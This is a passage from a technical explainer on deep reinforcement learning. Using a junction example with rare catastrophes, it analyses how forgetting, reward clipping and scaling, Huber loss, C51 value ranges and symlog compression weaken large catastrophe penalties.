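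FlashSAC also divides all rewards by a running scale that depends partly on the largest absolute return so far. If the critic's range were −5 to 5, a return of −1,000 would make the divisor at least 200. The catastrophe would keep its size relative to other rewards, but the difference between a fast safe trip and a slow safe one would shrink from 0.2 to at most 0.001.

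## Why do agents return to catastrophes they have been penalised for?

Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of it, so the critic keeps training on safe steps alone. Those updates also change the predicted value of the dangerous action, because the network uses shared weights for both. If that prediction rises above the predicted value of the safe alternative, the agent tries the dangerous action again and has to relearn to avoid it from another catastrophe.

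*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), an early version of their paper on intrinsic fear, calls this cycle the Sisyphean curse. The underlying problem is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training, whether or not that learning concerns disasters. A critic stored as a table does not forget in this way.

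### How the examples disappear

Suppose the agent at the junction takes the slow route except on 1 per cent of trips, when it picks a route at random. It then takes the fast route on one trip in 200 and has one catastrophe per 200,000 trips. A replay buffer of a million trips holds about five catastrophes, compared with about 1,000 if the agent always took the fast route. Only about one in 6,250 batches of 32 trips includes a catastrophe. If the random choices stop, the last catastrophe leaves the buffer within a million trips.

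Lipton and colleagues argue that even a buffer that keeps everything would not solve the problem, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the training data. If an agent has 100 catastrophes early on and none afterwards, then by its hundred-millionth step only about one in 31,000 random batches contains a catastrophe.

Data from a cautious policy can leave a critic uninformed in the same way. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic that learns only from the actions of a policy trained to stay safe. These data rarely include the actions a robot would use for its task, such as dragging a bag along a table, so the critic has little basis for estimating whether they are dangerous.

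### Why a larger penalty does not break the cycle

Suppose one road always ends in a catastrophe, while the alternative gives a reward of 0.8. The agent also has to drive regularly along four safe streets, each worth 0.9. The critic is linear, and the dangerous road's features have an overlap of 0.5 with those of each street, while the streets share no features with each other. The critic's prediction for the road is then always half the sum of its predictions for the streets. It starts at 1.8, which is higher than the alternative's 0.8, so the agent takes the road.

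With a penalty of C = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, one catastrophe lowers the road's prediction to about −98 and each street's to about −49. Safe trips then correct the streets' predictions, which also raises the road's. After 44 trips along each street, the road's prediction is above 0.8 again and the agent goes back to using the road. With a penalty of 1 million, this takes 110 trips along each street. The larger penalty lowers the road's prediction further, but it also creates larger errors in the safe streets' predictions, and correcting those errors raises the road's prediction back up.

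This critic has too few features to represent all five values correctly. A large network could represent them, but training on a batch of safe steps can still raise its prediction for the dangerous road, because nothing in the batch corrects it. An ordinary replay buffer also keeps a catastrophe for the same length of time regardless of the size of the penalty.

In some cases a larger penalty lengthens the interval between catastrophes. With the one-parameter policy at the junction, a catastrophe at C = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1 moved θ from 0 to −50. If updates for other states each raised θ by 0.001, θ would return to 0 after 50,000 updates. With C = 10,000 this would take 500,000 updates, so the larger penalty would delay the agent's return but not prevent it.

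### Adventure Seeker and intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the cycle. A player starts between 0.25 and 0.75 on a hill that runs from 0 to 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 up or down, with random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the current position. Going past either end of the hill is a catastrophe and ends the episode. The best policy is to climb when below a certain position and descend when above it.

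A DQN quickly learned a nearly optimal policy of this kind, but with further training it swung between that policy and one that always climbed, even at the edge. Its rate of catastrophes settled at a constant level. A DQN also kept failing at Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Learning on-policy, with an algorithm similar to SARSA, did not solve the problem.

The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability d(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last few states to a list of danger states and the earlier ones to a list of safe states. Both lists cover the whole of training. Every batch for this fear model draws half its states from each list, so danger states remain common in its training data however rare catastrophes become. The critic's target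 becomes

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The critic learns to avoid the states before a catastrophe without waiting for bootstrapping to carry the penalty back to them. A policy that drifts towards the edge therefore meets a penalty before it falls.

In Adventure Seeker, the researchers set λ to 40, applied the danger label to the last five states and phased in the fear factor over 1,000 moves. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a short warning period survived for millions of steps after a few hundred catastrophes, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN. In unsuccessful runs, the fear model detected the danger only about five moves ahead, too late to recover, so the researchers extended the label to 20 states.

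Agents trained with a fear factor of only 0.5 earned more reward than plain DQNs in all three Atari games tested. In *Seaquest*, however, their catastrophe rate was similar to that of the plain DQNs, because they eventually incurred more catastrophes in exchange for a higher score.

These experiments do not show that a large penalty fails. In Adventure Seeker, the plain DQN received no penalty for a fall and lost only the rewards it would have earned later. The intrinsic fear algorithm also subtracts λ at the catastrophe, so its agents received a penalty of 40. Testing a DQN with a reward of −40 for each fall would have separated the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of remembering catastrophes. The 2018 version's claim that large negative rewards stop working once catastrophes leave the buffer is therefore based on an argument about forgetting, not a direct test.

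Balanced batches also distort the fear model's estimate of risk. If the agent at the junction chose between the two routes by coin toss, all the danger examples and about half the safe examples would be fast trips, so the model would put the fast route's risk at about two thirds instead of 0.001. With λ = 40, that would lower the fast route's value by about 27, whether the designer rated the harm of a catastrophe at C = 1,000 or C = 150. Lipton and colleagues limit their method to catastrophes that a good policy never comes near, which excludes cases where a small risk is worth taking.

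### Large penalties in Pong and Road Runner

Saunders and colleagues tested large penalties on agents trained to play Atari games with A3C, an actor-critic method. The catastrophes they defined included moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong* and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Their main method blocked dangerous actions, but a baseline agent only received a penalty for them.

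They set the penalty above the best return that agents achieved without restrictions, by 46 points in *Pong* and 15,000 in *Road Runner*, so no later gain could make up for a catastrophe. The agent could also avoid these catastrophes at the last moment, so it did not have to learn about a one-in-a-thousand risk like the one at the junction. In *Space Invaders*, reward clipping ruled out a penalty of this size.

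Agents with neither blocking nor a penalty had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalised agents had far fewer, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero. In *Road Runner*, the penalised agent also got stuck at random times with a policy that made it die quickly, despite the large negative rewards.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained *Pong* agent attempted catastrophes with learning on and off. They also compared an agent that sampled its actions from the policy with one that always chose the most probable action.

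| Learning rate | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | sampled | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | most probable | 0.079 |
| 0 (learning off) | sampled | 0.003 |
| 0 (learning off) | most probable | 0 |

They ran this test on the agent whose attempts at dangerous actions they both blocked and penalised, so it is only indirect evidence about the baseline. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The agent's entropy bonus weight of 0.01 was far too small to justify a probability of 0.3 for such a heavily penalised action.

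Some penalised agents do learn to avoid a catastrophe. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used *Catcher*, a simplified version of *Pong* in which the agent does not have to interpret images, and gave a large negative reward whenever the paddle exceeded a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, the penalised agent performed nearly as well on average as one that a safety protocol kept below the limit, although its total return over those actions was about five times worse. The penalised agent had clearly learned to avoid the catastrophe most of the time, though average performance can hide an occasional relapse.

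### Forgetting or noisy updates?

The learning-rate test shows that continued updates cause most of the attempts at the dangerous action, but not why. The updates may make the agent forget the penalty because catastrophes have become too rare in the data, or they may be so noisy that the policy would keep changing even with plenty of examples. The test can't distinguish these explanations because turning learning off freezes the policy. If the dangerous action has a low probability at that moment, its probability stays low for the rest of the test under either explanation.

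The high rate for the agent that always chose the most probable action gives some support to the first explanation. An agent that samples its actions occasionally tries the dangerous one while its probability is still low, and the penalty lowers that probability again. An agent that always chooses the most probable action gets no such correction until the dangerous action becomes the most probable, and it may then repeat that action until enough updates make another one more probable.

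*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for noisy updates. In DQN-type agents playing Atari games, a single update changed the action that the critic ranked highest in roughly 10 per cent of states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median answer was 1,000. In *Pong*, each update still changed the highest-ranked action in about 5 per cent of states late in training, when the agent's performance had stopped improving.

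Schaul and colleagues tested whether changing data caused this by continuing to train a well-trained agent on data from a fixed policy. The changes continued at a similar rate. They also continued when the researchers replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns, but dropped sharply when only a linear critic could learn. The researchers think noisy updates to a deep network are the most likely cause. A steady supply of examples therefore might not stop an agent from changing which action it chooses.

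However, a large penalty should protect against this noise as long as the critic's estimates still reflect the penalty. In the same experiments, a method that widened the gap in value between the best action and the others substantially reduced the changes. If a critic correctly values an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe at −1,000 and the safe alternative at 0.8, small errors cannot reverse their order. Forgetting may first narrow the gap until ordinary noise can close it. At the junction, the correct gap is only about 0.8 even with C = 1,000, so noise could reverse the order before much forgetting had occurred.

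Forgetting and noise can also reinforce each other. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update changes the outputs of the critic and the policy for states outside the batch, and how unintended changes in one bias the training of the other. Some definitions do not separate forgetting from noise. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as the loss of earlier information during an update, as distinct from a justified change of belief. Under this definition, a noisy update that destroys what the critic had learned about a catastrophe would count as forgetting, even if the data still contained examples of it.

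If an agent returns to catastrophes because its training data lacks examples of them, storing and replaying past catastrophes should help, but if the updates are too noisy, the designer needs smaller or more reliable updates. An experiment could distinguish these causes by keeping the share of catastrophes in the training data constant and checking whether the agent still returns to them.

### Replaying catastrophes

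Replaying catastrophes more often has had mixed results. Lipton and colleagues sampled failures more often and found no improvement over the plain DQN. This is some evidence against missing data being the only reason agents return to catastrophes. However, the failures in those experiments carried no penalty, so replaying them taught the agent only that the rewards had stopped.

Prioritised replay can also let an agent forget catastrophes. Once the critic has learned the value of a certain catastrophe, its error is small, so the algorithm rarely draws that step again. Standard implementations update a step's priority only when they draw it, so if the critic's prediction later drifts, the priority may stay low for a long time. The buffer may also discard the step in the meantime.

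Another approach is to send the agent back to dangerous situations. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. The researchers saved the starting state of each episode that ended in a negative reward and started some later episodes from those states. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. This method gives the agent fresh experience of its current mistakes, but it requires a simulator because it causes more catastrophes by design.

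Storing catastrophes in a separate buffer prevents safe steps from displacing them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on five simulated control tasks with a reward of −100 for a catastrophe. Their unprotected agent, which used a learned model of the environment, kept having catastrophes after its performance had levelled off. A second agent, which stored safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers, had significantly fewer catastrophes, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the buffers. But this agent also had a system that blocked dangerous actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the buffers.

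Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use the same design for a simulated four-legged robot. Falls become rare as the policy improves, and the researchers expect a safety critic trained on ordinary data to forget how falls happen, so they include a fixed share of unsafe examples in each of the critic's batches. In safety training for language models, *Self-ReSET* (2026) similarly stores the beginnings of unsafe chains of reasoning that the current model produces, and trains the model to recover from them.

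### Tests with recent agents

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm several parts of the cycle, but they measure lost skills or general safety costs rather than returns to a heavily penalised disaster. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the replay buffer's role. Simulated cars trained on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill soon after the second task began. SAC, with a buffer of 1 million steps, kept it until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had replaced half of the first task's examples.

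Agents that practised all four tasks in random order learned them about as well as agents trained on a single task, so the networks could hold all the skills at once, and the order of the data caused the forgetting. Nolle and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. PPO's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of training without this method, and by 76 with the method's best settings.

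Forgetting also occurs when the task never changes, because the agent's data changes as it improves. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) reduced this kind of forgetting in agents with very small memories by changing the network's activation function. This approach directly addresses the overlap between states, so it could in principle protect what a critic has learned about a catastrophe after examples of it have disappeared from the data.

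Methods designed for safety can still forget what they learned earlier. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), methods that track safety as a separate cost had fewer violations than plain PPO, but they forgot more than methods designed for continual learning, which had higher safety costs. A method that combined the two aims had the lowest safety cost and the second-lowest forgetting in one set of tests, but earned less reward.

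Language models may forget less during reinforcement learning than during fine-tuning on example answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics questions hardly changed a 3-billion-parameter model's scores on earlier benchmarks, whereas fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. The model forgot less when its output probabilities shifted less during training, and reinforcement learning shifted them less than fine-tuning did. A penalty large enough to change the model substantially in a few updates could remove that advantage.

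## What does reward clipping do to a catastrophe penalty?

Reward clipping shrinks a catastrophe penalty before the agent learns from it. When Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven Atari games in 2013, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They clipped rewards during training so that one learning rate would suit every game, but tested the agents on the original scores.

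*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that the 2015 version of DQN instead clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. The two rules have the same effect in Atari games, where rewards are whole numbers, but they differ at the junction because the slow route's reward is 0.8, which clipping leaves unchanged.

| Rule | Slow | Safe fast trip | Catastrophe | Expected return, fast | Better route |
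|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.8 | 1 | −1,000 | −0.001 | slow |
| Range from −1 to 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.998 | fast |
| Sign only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.998 | slow, by 0.002 |

With range clipping, the agent takes the fast route whether the designer sets the penalty C to 1 or to a billion. It would switch to the slow route only if more than one in ten fast trips ended in catastrophe.

The sign rule favors the slow route, but only because it also removes the fast route's advantage of 0.2 on ordinary trips. It would favor the slow route even at C = 150, where going fast is the better choice. An agent would also need about 16,000 fast trips to estimate the margin of 0.002 to within a quarter of its size. A slight change to the task reverses the choice. If a vehicle could finish five fast trips in the time that four slow ones take, the total reward under the sign rule would be 4.99 for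 going fast and 4 for going slow.

### Counting rewards instead of adding them

That reversal is an example of a general effect. van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in most Atari games the nonzero rewards lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded rather than the sum of its rewards. Ignoring discounting, its return is the number of positive rewards minus the number of negative ones, so ten rewards of 1 count for more than one reward of 100.

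Clipping can also make an agent prefer a catastrophe to several minor harms. Suppose a driver can avoid a crash with a penalty of 1,000 only by scraping two parked cars, each with a penalty of 1. Under the original rewards, the crash penalty is 500 times the total for the two scrapes. Clipping rewards to [-1, 1] reduces the crash penalty to 1 but leaves the total for the scrapes at 2, so an agent maximizing clipped reward should crash.

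More training cannot recover the differences in reward size that clipping removes, because they are missing from every training example. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping can make the best policy unattainable. With range clipping at the junction, better training only makes the agent go fast more reliably.

### The *Space Invaders* baseline

Saunders and colleagues met this limit in *Space Invaders*, where they defined a catastrophe as the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. They used Double DQN with every reward clipped to 1 or −1, so they could not make the penalty larger than the total discounted return, something they did in *Pong* and *Road Runner*. In *Road Runner* they divided all rewards by 100 instead of clipping them, which keeps the ratio between a penalty and an ordinary reward.

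If an agent hits an invader every 20 steps and γ is 0.99, its future hits have a discounted value of about 5. Clipping limits the penalty to 1, the same size as the reward for hitting one invader. If a shot through the barrier leads to one extra hit soon afterwards, the reward for that hit almost cancels the penalty for the shot.

The penalised agent kept causing catastrophes, but clipping may not have been the reason. A player could cut a slit through a barrier and fire from behind it. The DQN agent did not appear to do this, and blocking the strategy did not harm performance, so even a penalty of 1 may have outweighed the strategy's benefit. The agent also chose 1 per cent of its actions at random late in training, which could explain some of the shots. A comparison with an unclipped agent would be needed to separate these causes.

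### Atari games without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues provide the best comparison of play with and without reward clipping. They trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games both ways, using PopArt to keep the unclipped agent's targets at a manageable scale. They also removed error clipping, a separate limit on the critic's updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward clipping.

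In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost earns 100 to 1,600 points, while eating a pellet earns far less. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, and the clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts. The unclipped agent learned to hunt them and scored nearly twice as much.

In *Time Pilot*, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher. The unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to its next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the unclipped agent's lower score partly to discounting. With γ = 0.99, both agents effectively considered only the next dozen or so seconds, so an agent that counted points accurately over that period could still do poorly over the whole game.

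| Game | Score with clipping | Score without clipping, with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| *Centipede* | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| *Gopher* | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| *Time Pilot* | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| *Video Pinball* | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| *Star Gunner* | 60,142 | 589 |

The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a median improvement of 0.4 per cent and a mean improvement of 34 per cent, after adjusting each game's scores for the gap between random and human play. The median is the safer figure, because the raw scores and the formula in the paper's appendix do not give the reported mean. In that calculation, *Video Pinball* alone would lower the mean by about 315 percentage points.

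These games provide little evidence about large penalties because few of them have any. A randomly acting agent had an average score below −100 in only two of the 57, *Pitfall* and *Skiing*. The unclipped agent scored slightly better than the clipped one in *Pitfall* and much worse in *Skiing*.

The small median difference is also an argument for clipping, which is far simpler than PopArt and often performs about as well. Mnih and colleagues used the same network, algorithm and settings for all seven of their games, and DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on every one with no sign of divergence. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) supports clipping for PPO as well. It tests PPO with several stabilising techniques from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. The techniques made little difference when rewards were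 clipped. Without clipping, they recovered most of the performance that PPO had with it, but still fell slightly short.

### Scaling first, then clipping

A less drastic form of clipping is common in agents trained with PPO. As *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) describes, the standard code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting the mean. It then clips the result, usually at ±5 or ±10.

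Dividing the rewards can greatly improve performance. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated movement tasks. A constant divisor worked as well as the running one. Dividing by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the clip that follows is what makes the catastrophe penalty less severe relative to other rewards.

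Two widely used software libraries handle that clip differently. Both offer wrappers, which are code that sits between the environment and the agent and can alter the rewards.

| Wrapper | What it does by default |
|---|---|
| `VecNormalize` (Stable-Baselines3) | scales rewards, then clips them at ±10 |
| `AtariWrapper` (Stable-Baselines3) | replaces rewards with −1, 0 or 1 according to their sign |
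| `NormalizeReward` (Gymnasium) | scales rewards without clipping them |
| `ClipReward` (Gymnasium) | clips rewards only at limits that the designer supplies |

By default, turning on "reward normalization" limits the catastrophe penalty in Stable-Baselines3, a library of training algorithms, but not in Gymnasium, a library of environments. Both scaling wrappers use γ = 0.99 for the rolling sum. The defaults appear in Stable-Baselines3's *Vectorized Environments* and *Atari Wrappers* and in Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers*.

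### When the clip at ±10 takes effect

When every episode has a single step, as at the junction, the rolling sum is just the latest reward. Suppose the agent always goes fast and a catastrophe occurs with probability p. The standard deviation of the reward is

σ = (C + 1) √(p(1 − p)) ≈ C√p

Dividing −C by σ gives about −1/√p. C cancels out, so a catastrophe has the same scaled size whether C is 1,000 or 1 million. The clip at ±10 takes effect when p falls below about 0.01, because 1/√p then exceeds 10.

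At the junction, σ is 31.6. Scaling changes the reward for a safe fast trip to 0.032, for a slow trip to 0.025 and for a catastrophe to −31.6, which the clip then reduces in size to −10. In the original units, −10 equals a penalty of 10 × 31.6 = 316. The expected loss from catastrophes falls from 1 per fast trip to 0.32, and the fast route is worth 0.68. The slow route is still better, so clipping removes two thirds of the penalty here without changing the agent's choice.

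Clipping removes more of the penalty as the catastrophe becomes rarer. In the table, C always equals 1/p, so the expected penalty before clipping is 1 in every row.

| Risk on the fast route | C | Scaled catastrophe before the clip | Equivalent penalty after the clip | Expected cost left | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | −9.95 | 100 | 1 | slow |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −31.6 | 316 | 0.32 | slow |
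| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | −100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | fast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | −316 | 3,162 | 0.03 | fast |

With C = 100,000 and a risk of 1 in 100,000, clipping leaves only 3 per cent of the expected penalty. The fast route is then worth about 0.97, so the agent takes it, even though the slow route is clearly better under the designer's rewards. In this series of examples, the choice changes at a risk of about 1 in 2,500.

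A larger C still has some effect, unlike under a fixed clip at −1, because it raises σ and so shrinks the ordinary rewards while the catastrophe stays at −10. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, C would have to exceed about 632,000 to make the slow route better, compared with 19,999 without the clip. But the difference between a slow trip and a safe fast one would then shrink from 0.2 to 0.0001, which would be hard for a neural network to learn.

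The order of clipping and scaling also matters. If a designer using Gymnasium clips raw rewards at ±10 before scaling them, every penalty above 10 becomes 10. The fast route at the junction is then worth 0.989, and increasing C further does not change that value.

### A limit that moves with the agent's behaviour

The running standard deviation σ depends on how often the agent goes fast. If it does so on only a fraction f of trips, catastrophes make up a fraction fp of all rewards, and σ falls roughly in proportion to √f. In the original units, the clip at ±10 falls by the same factor. For the junction with C = 1,000, the equivalent penalty is about 316 × √f.

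While the agent takes the fast route on every trip, the equivalent penalty is 316, which correctly makes the slow route better. As the agent learns to go slow, the penalty shrinks. Once fast trips make up less than about 40 per cent of the data used to compute σ, the penalty falls below the threshold of 199 and the fast route has the higher scaled return. An agent that responded accurately to these rewards would therefore hover around 40 per cent fast trips, with one catastrophe in every 2,500 trips, even with no forgetting in the critic.

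The first catastrophe also changes the scale of every later reward. Before it occurs, an agent that chooses its route by coin toss receives only rewards of 0.8 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.1, so dividing by it gives scaled rewards of about 8 and 10. If the agent took the fast route on 90 per cent of trips, both scaled rewards would exceed the limit of 10, and clipping would make them equal.

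The Stable-Baselines3 code adds each new reward to the running statistics before scaling that reward. If the coin-tossing agent has its first catastrophe on trip 2,000 and the statistics weight all trips equally, σ jumps from 0.1 to about 22. Clipping limits the catastrophe's scaled reward to −10, while the next ordinary rewards scale to about 0.036 and 0.045. A critic that had learned to predict 8 and 10 now receives targets more than 200 times smaller, so its ordinary predictions are wrong even though clipping has limited the error on the catastrophe.

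According to a note in its source code, Gymnasium's scaling wrapper has this dependence and will not scale rewards correctly if it is new or the policy has changed recently. Without a clip, however, the wrapper still divides every reward at a given moment by the same number, so the catastrophe penalty keeps its size relative to ordinary rewards once σ settles.

Longer episodes make the clip at ±10 more severe, because the wrapper updates its statistics at every step and a catastrophe takes up only one step. In the earlier example with 100 stretches per route, going fast gains 20 per trip and C must exceed 20,000 without discounting. A catastrophe on one trip in a thousand is one step in 100,000. If the designer sets C to 40,000 and the agent always goes fast, σ is about 128 and the clip reduces the penalty to the equivalent of about 1,280. The expected penalty is about 1.3 per trip, far too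 little to offset the gain of 20.

A designer can detect this loss of severity by comparing the rewards before and after the wrapper. In Stable-Baselines3, the function `get_original_reward` returns the unscaled rewards from the latest step. Logging the worst of these next to the worst scaled reward would show that a catastrophe penalty of −40,000 reached the learner as −10.

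## Which other parts of a training system limit the penalty's effect?

Turning off reward clipping does not by itself restore the full effect of a catastrophe penalty, because standard versions of DQN also clip the error between the target and the critic's prediction. At the junction, clipping errors has almost the same effect as clipping rewards. The fast route is worth 0.998 with clipped rewards, and the critic learns a value of about 0.999 for it with full-size rewards and clipped errors.

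The table shows the values a critic learns for the two routes under several such devices when C = 1,000. The critic stores a separate value for each route, samples its training trips uniformly and trains until its predictions settle.

| Device in the critic | Fast route | Slow route | Slow is better if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (squared error) | −0.001 | 0.8 | 199 |
| Errors clipped at 1 | 0.999 | 0.8 | no value is enough |
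| Values limited to −10 to 10 | 0.989 | 0.8 | no value is enough |
| Logarithmic compression | 0.985 | 0.8 | about 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Square-root compression | 0.889 | 0.8 | about 2,500 |

### Error clipping

Clipping errors at 1 amounts to using the Huber loss, which equals ½e² for an error e between −1 and 1 and |e| − ½ for larger errors. Its slope is e for a small error and never exceeds 1 in size. Suppose the prediction for the fast route is q, somewhere between 0 and 1. A safe trip pulls it up in proportion to 1 − q, and a catastrophe pulls it down in proportion to 1, whatever the value of C. The prediction settles where the two pulls balance:

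0.999 × (1 − q) = 0.001 × 1, which gives q ≈ 0.999

The critic's estimates therefore depend on how often catastrophes happen but hardly at all on how bad they are. The slow route would get the higher estimate only if more than one in six fast trips ended in a catastrophe. If more than half did, the fast route's estimated value would suddenly drop to almost −1,000. A higher clipping threshold raises the limit in proportion, and at the junction a threshold of about 200 is enough to give the slow route the higher estimate.

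Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, do the same calculation for an action that yields a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Its true value is 1, but the Huber loss gives an estimate of 1/99. This error changes which action looks best at the junction, but they point out that it does not in their example, because the alternative yields 2.

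Prioritised replay can cancel the effect of error clipping because it replays catastrophes more often. At C = 1,000, if the algorithm draws trips in proportion to their errors and doesn't correct for the uneven sampling, the fast route's value settles at exactly its true value, −0.001. The exact match is partly luck. At C = 150, the same method gives about 0.61 instead of 0.849, and the agent wrongly takes the slow route. A common milder setting, which raises each error to the power 0.6, gives 0.82 at C = 1,000, so the agent takes the fast route. Fully correcting for the uneven sampling brings the value back to 0.999.

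Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof used squared error in all their experiments, so they did not test this combination. They tested rare penalties in five small video games by subtracting 30 from 2 per cent of positive rewards and raising the others to keep the average the same. In *Freeway*, the agent averaged a return of 49.1 over training with uniform replay and 1.8 with prioritised replay. A critic can therefore learn from rare penalties of that size with squared error and uniform replay, although −30 is a milder outlier than −1,000.

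Averaging the errors for each state before applying the Huber function avoids the bias. Patterson, Liao and White (2022) propose this method in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* and explain that DQN applies the function to each sampled error and then averages. For a critic stored as a table, this gives the true expected return, so the fast route would be worth −0.001. The method has to learn an additional quantity to estimate those averages, and at the junction that estimate would depend on the same rare catastrophes.

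Patterson and colleagues also argue against caring about the exact size of a penalty. An agent walking beside a cliff needs to learn only that stepping off is worse than walking on, and a squared-error critic may waste its limited capacity on predicting exactly how much worse. In one of their tests, the first state had a 1 per cent chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1,000, and the critic had only five features for all the states. The best solution under their Huber loss was slightly more accurate overall than the best under squared error. The argument holds when an action is certain to be disastrous, but at the junction, which route is better depends on the size of the penalty.

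In other settings, people use the Huber loss because it is less sensitive to rare, extreme targets. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) uses it because corrupted records of what followed an action produced extreme targets that damaged the critic. A genuine catastrophe can look just like a corrupted record, so the Huber loss reduces the influence of both.

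### Fixed value ranges

Some critics predict a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns and use the average as the value. C51, the first widely used algorithm of this kind, uses 51 possible returns, which its Atari version spaces evenly from −10 to 10. If a target falls between two of them, the algorithm splits its probability between those two. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this step preserves the average as long as every target lies within the range.

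C51 moves any target outside its value range to the nearest end of that range. At the junction, −1,000 becomes −10, and the fast route's value is 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989. The C51 code that Bista prints does this in a single line, which a designer who changes only the reward function would have no reason to check. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) uses the same step.

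The obvious remedy is to widen the range. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that C51 often needs a new range when the size of the rewards changes. But a wider range makes small errors in probability matter more. If 51 values cover −1,000 to 10, they are 20.2 apart, and the difference between a slow trip and a safe fast one is a shift of one percentage point in probability from one value to the next. Giving the slow route a false 0.1 per cent chance of −1,000 would lower its estimated value by about 1.

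With a wide enough range, however, this kind of critic can limit the size of each update while still counting the penalty in full. It learns by classification, and the slope of the loss with respect to each output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. This limits how much a catastrophe can change the outputs in one update, as error clipping does. But the loss is lowest when the critic assigns −1,000 its true probability of 0.001, and the average is then −0.001.

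Farebrother and colleagues found that classification also helps with ordinary rewards. Their preferred version, which spreads each target over several neighbouring values, improved performance by 67 per cent over squared error in a large-scale robot manipulation task. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets. They did not test rare extreme penalties, so it is still unclear whether a large network would learn a probability of 0.001 accurately enough.

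Other critics predict quantiles of the return, such as its median, so they need no fixed range. Many of them use a version of the Huber loss. According to *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024), several methods use a threshold of 1 that was chosen without examining its effect. With that threshold and 200 evenly spaced quantiles, the critic would estimate the fast route's value at about 0.994 for any large C.

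### Value compression

Value compression trains the critic on a squashed version of each target, so that very large returns produce moderate errors. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which introduced DreamerV3, define a function they call symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

It turns −1,000 into −6.91, 1 into 0.693 and 0.8 into 0.588. If a critic with squared error learns these compressed targets directly, it learns their average:

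fast: 0.999 × 0.693 + 0.001 × (−6.91) = 0.686

slow: 0.588

The agent chooses the fast route, which has a value of 0.985 after the compression is reversed. Multiplying the penalty C by ten lowers the compressed average by only another 0.0023, so C would need 46 digits to change the choice.

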